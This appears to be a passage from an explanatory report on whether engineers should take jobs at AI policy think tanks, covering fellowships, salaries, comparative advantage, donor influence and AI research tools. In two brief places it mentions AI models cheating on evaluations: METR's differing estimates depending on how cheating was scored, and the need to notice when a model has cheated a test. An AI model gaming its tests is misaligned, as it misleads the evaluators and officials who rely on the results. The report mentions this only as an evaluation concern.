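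80,000 Hours suggests that someone with a computing degree and no policy record can quickly establish credibility with a single substantial, widely read analysis of a narrow technical issue. It offers no data on how often this works, but the advice makes sense given what centres ask for. One good project can supply both a code sample and a writing sample, and it shows that the candidate can draw a recommendation from a measurement.

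For example, a candidate could test IAPS's proposal to check a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. They could measure reply times between rented servers in known cities and see how much ordinary network delays weaken the check. If each millisecond of round trip allows for 150 kilometres of distance, a 15-millisecond reply from a server 1,000 kilometres away would prove only that it was within 2,250 kilometres. The candidate could then work out where a regulator would need to put trusted servers to tell whether a chip was in a permitted or a restricted country. They could explain the answer in two pages that an official could use, and attach the code so that an employer could check the work.

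A project like this won't replace the six years of management experience that RAND wants from its research lead. It would be more useful for the IAPS post, which lists no degree requirement, or for the CSET data scientist post, where graduate coursework can count towards the two years of experience.

### Fellowships

Fellowships let people try policy work before a centre commits to hiring them. As part of its expansion in Washington, GovAI took 13 fellows in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026. Fellows spend the first two weeks of the three-month programme exploring the field and the rest on a supervised research project of their choice. The winter 2027 programme pays $21,000, equivalent to $84,000 a year, plus travel support. It has no strict degree requirements and is open to promising undergraduates, engineers and people changing careers.

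The Washington fellowship is only for people who already have the right to work in the United States. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* pays £12,000 and can sponsor temporary visas, so it is more realistic for many foreign applicants. People who don't want to write a research paper could consider GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, for which partners have proposed projects. In summer 2026 the partners included the UK's AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

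The Horizon fellowship places people with host organisations and pays a full-time salary and benefits once the placement starts. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), nearly all fellows find a host and most get several offers. That rate covers only people who have already passed written questions, interviews, reference checks and a paid work test, so it doesn't measure an applicant's chance of getting into the fellowship.

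None of these programmes guarantees a permanent job. GovAI says its alumni have gone on to governments, think tanks and AI companies, but gives no placement rate. The May 2026 review lists roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships and includes a guess that several hundred people finish them each year. Many of those people will be looking for work at centres with only a few dozen staff, although governments and companies hire them too.

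### Pay, job security and the work itself

The largest cost is pay. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* offers $320,000 to $850,000 for work similar to that of RAND's cyber testing team, so the bottom of its range is almost $60,000 above the top of RAND's. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, a job building safeguards against misuse, pays $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity, up from the $295,000 to $445,000 advertised in February 2026. Junior policy posts can pay far less than the research lead's salary. The lowest grade in RAND's 2025 advert for evaluations associates started at $47,100.

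Engineers can also influence policy from inside AI companies. Anthropic's team belongs to the company's policy organisation, and its researchers build demonstrations for policymakers. An engineer who turns down such a job for one at RAND gives up a lot of money, mainly in return for independence from the company whose models they may be testing.

RAND's technical posts and the IAPS post also have fixed terms, which could make it hard to take on a project that needs several years. The advert for the RAND research lead post gives two different terms, so an applicant would need to ask which is correct. Industry jobs are not necessarily more secure. OpenAI describes its post as at-will, meaning the company can end the employment at any time, but the employee does not have to plan around an end date.

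Foreign candidates have fewer choices. NIST requires US citizenship at its testing centre, and both CSET posts in the table exclude anyone who needs a sponsor to work in the United States. In 2025, RAND required candidates for an AI security policy lead post to be able to obtain a security clearance, though it only preferred this for the cyber testing post. IAPS can hire in most countries and lets staff work remotely, but it pays 10% more in Washington and San Francisco because it values in-person meetings there.

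The jobs also differ in how much a new hire will build. CSET's *Software Engineer* describes a job spent mostly on programming, but the products are websites, data pipelines and tools for collecting information from the web, so it would not suit someone hoping to train AI models. RAND's research lead manages budgets and staff, and the IAPS researcher writes. Job board categories can be misleading. One board filed RAND's policy resident under software engineering and data science, although the duties are policy research, briefings and coordination.

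## When an engineer adds more than a policy specialist

How much an engineer adds to a policy centre depends partly on who else could do the work. Economists say a person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work by doing it than their colleagues would, even if a colleague is better at the task.

### Dividing the work

A hypothetical centre has two employees, an engineer and a policy analyst, and each can spend the month running tests, writing briefs or doing some of both.

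| | Tests in a full month | Briefs in a full month | Cost of one brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 4 | 4 | 1 test |
| Analyst | 1 | 3 | 1/3 of a test |

Suppose the centre needs three briefs this month. The engineer is faster than the analyst at both writing briefs and running tests, but the centre can run more tests if the analyst writes the briefs. The engineer can then run four tests. If the engineer writes the briefs instead, that takes three-quarters of the month and leaves time for one test. The analyst can run one more, for a total of two.

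The example leaves out the time both people spend in meetings where the engineer explains the results to the analyst. If the engineer also writes whatever briefs the analyst no longer has time for, the gain disappears once these meetings take up two-sevenths of the month, or about six working days. Three briefs should not need that much explaining, but a long and unfamiliar study might.

The example also assumes that all briefs are equally good. METR got different estimates for one model depending on how it scored cheating. A writer who didn't understand the scoring could easily have reported one figure without the explanation, while someone who could both run the test and write the brief would probably have caught the mistake. To guard against such mistakes, the engineer could check the analyst's draft, which would take less time than writing the brief. Think tanks can also hire analysts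 who can follow technical work. CSET expects all its research analysts to engage with technical literature and to build and analyse datasets, whatever their subject.

Comparative advantage helps a manager divide work among existing staff, but it doesn't settle whom to hire. Two engineers as fast as the one in the invented example could write three briefs and run five tests, which is one more test than the mixed pair. Whether to hire a second engineer for that extra test depends on the difference in salary and on whether the centre can find one who writes as well as the first.

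### How much technical knowledge is enough

People with technical backgrounds may underrate what they can contribute to policy, according to 80,000 Hours' *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI* (March 2024). Experts working in Washington told the organisation that policy employers can be eager for candidates with qualifications some people consider modest, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science.

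A longer 2025 guide, written by a contractor for Open Philanthropy, points out that laws and executive orders often leave the technical details for others to work out, and that some influential policymakers lack basic knowledge. In one anecdote, a policymaker learned that fine-tuning a model (training it further for a new purpose) takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train it initially. The policymaker then apparently came to favour restrictions on releasing certain models openly.

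If the anecdote is accurate, a single technical fact can change an official's position. But anyone who had read about fine-tuning could have supplied that fact, so the story is a better argument for technical literacy than for hiring engineers. The guide's examples of testing models, securing them and designing controls for chips make a stronger case for hiring engineers, because that work requires building things.

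Jamie B, a former machine learning engineer who moved towards AI governance, doubts that the work requires a technical background. Jamie B thinks it is more useful to know how AI companies train, test and release models, and how their engineers think. A few friends in the industry can teach that better than an online course, in Jamie B's view. Jamie B also thinks policy people need slightly more than a superficial understanding of technical topics. For example, they should be able to learn from a few papers that watermarking means tagging a model's output as AI-generated, and that no reliable method existed when Jamie B was writing.

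Jamie B offered this as a quick take without much justification, and someone who has worked as an engineer may underestimate how much that experience helps them read the papers. Reading also has limits. If a legislature wanted to require watermarks, somebody would have to decide how much editing a mark must survive and then test whether any method met that standard. Reuel and colleagues found many such gaps between what policies demand and what existing tools can do. Published results can also mislead, as Grok's low score in the RAND test could have.

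Jamie B is probably right about policy outputs that rest on established findings, such as a comparison of two bills or a short explanation of how fine-tuning works. An engineer adds more when the finding doesn't exist yet or there is reason to doubt it. Even then, a centre could pay a contractor to run a well-defined test. A permanent engineer is more useful for questions that are hard to define, such as how well developers will be able to train a model across many scattered sites. A 2023 set of interviews with people hiring in AI governance gave this as an example of a question that is hard to contract out, because part of the job is working out what to ask.

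### Where technical skill is not enough

Technical staff can also steer a project towards the parts they understand best. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, warns that officials have handed too much of AI policy to technologists, who cannot speak with authority on AI's effects on jobs, law or education. Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, accepts that government needs more technical capacity but objects to putting technologists in charge of everything. At the time, 22 of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives.

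The main example is a task force that studied whether to create a shared national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page final report described in detail how to run the service, but only two paragraphs covered the problem the service was meant to solve, which was that computing costs might be keeping people outside the big companies from innovating. Mittelsteadt considers this a question for economists and says market research suggests that computing costs are usually not a substantial barrier.

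The task force could answer that its job was to study how to create such a resource, so Congress should have expected design details. The Biden administration also assigned an economist and a policy expert to support it, but the report still contained little about the underlying problem. Adding a specialist evidently does not help much if that person can't change the question being studied. An economist could not have settled the matter alone, either. Whether computing costs shut someone out depends on what they want to build, and an engineer can estimate how much computing that would take.

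Mittelsteadt's warning applies most clearly to questions about markets, employment and law. It applies less to think tanks than to the task force, because engineers are usually a minority at think tanks. At a small centre with only one engineer, a more likely danger is that nobody else can check what the engineer says.

Research can answer the right question well and still go unused. In *Troubling translation*, Meyer (2025) and three co-authors from the research institute Data & Society question whether researchers mainly need to translate their findings for policymakers. They studied a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, which Data & Society describes as a peer learning group of scholars, researchers and government leaders. They conclude that simplified communication is not enough, and that researchers also need to build relationships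 with the people who make and carry out policy.

Two case studies can't show how much relationships matter in general, and the second is a programme run by the institute where three of the paper's four authors work. The paper is about sociotechnical research, which studies technology together with the social conditions around it, so it is only indirect evidence about engineers. Oduro and Kneese (2024), from the same school of thought, address engineers' tests in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, arguing that technical assessments alone cannot govern AI because a system's performance and harms depend on who runs it and where.

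Relationships with officials probably matter most for learning which decision is coming, when it will be made and what an official has the power to do. An engineer on a three-year term may leave just as those contacts become useful, so a centre needs other staff to maintain them. But an adviser with good contacts can get a hearing for a weak result as easily as for a strong one, and an official who trusts the adviser may check the evidence less carefully.

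### Government and company jobs

An engineer who could join a think tank could often work for a government or an AI company instead. A think tank can interview people, but it lacks the government's power to demand documents. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, draws on three years as a technologist and aide in Congress. One House subcommittee spent 16 months investigating competition among Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook, and it received almost 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people.

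Few people are available for such work. House committees had 2,233 staff in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023. Most of the fall came between 1994 and 1995, when the new Republican majority cut committee staff from 1,947 to 1,258. These figures cover all House committee staff, so they show that Congress has less capacity than it used to, but not how many engineers it needs or whether it has jobs for them. Lenhart's complaint is that Congress has not funded enough of these jobs.

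The shortage leaves congressional staff overstretched, so they rely more on outside research and have less time to check it for mistakes. According to the 2025 guide, they often adopt think tanks' ideas with little change. An engineer inside Congress could check many outside proposals, which may be worth more than writing another one. But congressional aides usually cover several subjects and work in a partisan office, so an engineer who wants to spend the year on chip security would be better off at a think tank.

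AI companies offer better pay and earlier access to the technology. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Frazier and Bharat Chandar write that people inside the companies use models months ahead of those available to the public. For the median researcher at OpenAI, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Frazier and Chandar, who work at universities, worry that expertise is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower", and that society could lose the outside experts it needs to govern what the companies build.

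Tech companies are also recruiting outside computer science. Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May to study AI's effects on jobs. Some observers feared that corporate backing would distort their research. A think tank that competes with these companies for technical staff may therefore have to compete for its policy specialists too.

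An engineer who wants to test unreleased models or fix a company's security will usually get more done by working at the company, since outsiders need its permission to see the evidence and to publish it. Research on chip smuggling or export thresholds requires much less inside access, and a regulator has good reason to prefer a source that doesn't sell AI or buy the chips. One more engineer also makes a larger difference to a think tank team of three than to a company that employs hundreds.

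### Donors and company ties

Independence from AI companies is one of the main reasons to do this work at a think tank, so critics have looked closely at who pays for it. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, described the funder as having ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and called its influence covert.

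That December, Politico reported on RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz demanded an explanation from RAND in a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on AI safety. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress the month before. Cruz also pointed to personal links with AI companies. In September 2023 Anthropic had named RAND's president, Jason Matheny, as one of five members of a trust that oversees the company, and an adjunct RAND scientist sat on OpenAI's board until that November.

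According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. RAND says that all its research reports are peer reviewed and do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors. Peer review can catch a bad method, but it can't show whether a donor's interests influenced the choice of subject, and it doesn't cover drafts that staff send privately to officials.

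Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, so Cruz was wrong to describe it as the charitable arm of the AI companies. But Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer stands to gain personally, but a charity that holds the shares still benefits if Anthropic does well.

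The gifts to RAND were large and came with few formal restrictions. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million in October 2023, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Biden signed the order at the end of that month, so this gift came too late to pay for much of the drafting. Open Philanthropy later gave another $6 million on the same terms, and Matheny allocated the money to one of the two centres that became CAST. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million for several programmes, including policy training and a fund for research on emerging technology. Leaving the decisions to Matheny gave Open Philanthropy less control over individual projects, but it had already funded CSET under his leadership and knew what kind of work to expect.

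CSET has faced similar criticism. While Matheny worked in the Biden White House, Ben Buchanan joined from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan, who helped design the chip export controls, told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

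One funder has supported several of the centres, the fellowships that supply some of their staff and some of the careers advice that encourages engineers to apply. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* traced IAPS's early funding to the same source. The most likely effect is on which questions get studied and who gets hired to study them. None of this shows that a donor changed a technical finding, and donors may not need to interfere because, as the Washington Examiner acknowledges, they often choose people who already agree with them.

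Engineers have one advantage over other policy staff. If they publish their code and data, a sceptic can repeat their tests without trusting the think tank's funder. The choice of what to test is harder to check, because nobody can inspect studies that were never funded.

### Whether coding skill will stay scarce

The case for hiring engineers also depends on how much of their work AI can take over. RAND is developing AI analysts that are meant to perform CAST's research "at machine speed and scale". Elsewhere in the organisation, researchers already use simpler tools. In RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026), William Marcellino, who oversees the tools' development, describes one that answers questions by searching thousands of RAND reports and another that finds patterns across transcripts from 100 or 200 interviews. Marcellino himself came to RAND as a linguist rather than an engineer.

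Some of the tools are designed for people who can't program. Andy Skelton, a data scientist at RAND Europe, works on interfaces that let non-technical researchers cover more material and spend their time on interpretation and judgement. Building such tools creates work for engineers now, but if the tools work, policy analysts will need less help with routine data tasks.

RAND has also tested how well language models handle the kind of reports it publishes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a set of claims that varied in how faithful they were to published research reports. The models had to sort each claim into one of six categories of truthfulness. A true-or-false choice would have hidden the difference between, for example, a partly inaccurate claim and one that the report doesn't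 support at all.

The systems were right between 48% and 54% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 17% if the six categories were equally common, so the systems clearly did better than chance, but not well enough for an analyst to rely on their verdicts. The team had also tried to generate the claims automatically, but AI was not good at writing complex, high-quality ones, so people had to refine or correct much of the output.

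These were preliminary results from baseline systems, and Abdurahaman and colleagues recommend trying newer reasoning models and better ways of supplying context. The models available at the end of 2026 would probably do better. The test is also weak evidence about programming. Checking whether a claim matches a report is closer to a policy analyst's work, and if anything the results suggest that AI had further to go there than in writing code. Producing code is unlikely to be the main constraint for long at OpenAI, where researchers already rely heavily on agents.

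The effect on hiring depends on who gains more from the tools. Suppose they allow the analyst in the invented centre to run four tests a month instead of one, while nothing else changes. In the time it takes each of them to write a brief, the analyst could now run one and a third tests, but the engineer could still run only one. The engineer should therefore write the three briefs, which would leave the centre with five tests instead of the four it would get if the analyst wrote them. If the tools also made the engineer four times faster at testing, the analyst should go back to writing. The tools are more likely to help only the analyst on routine tests with settled methods, and to help both equally on new tests, where someone still has to notice that a model has cheated or that the test measured the wrong thing.
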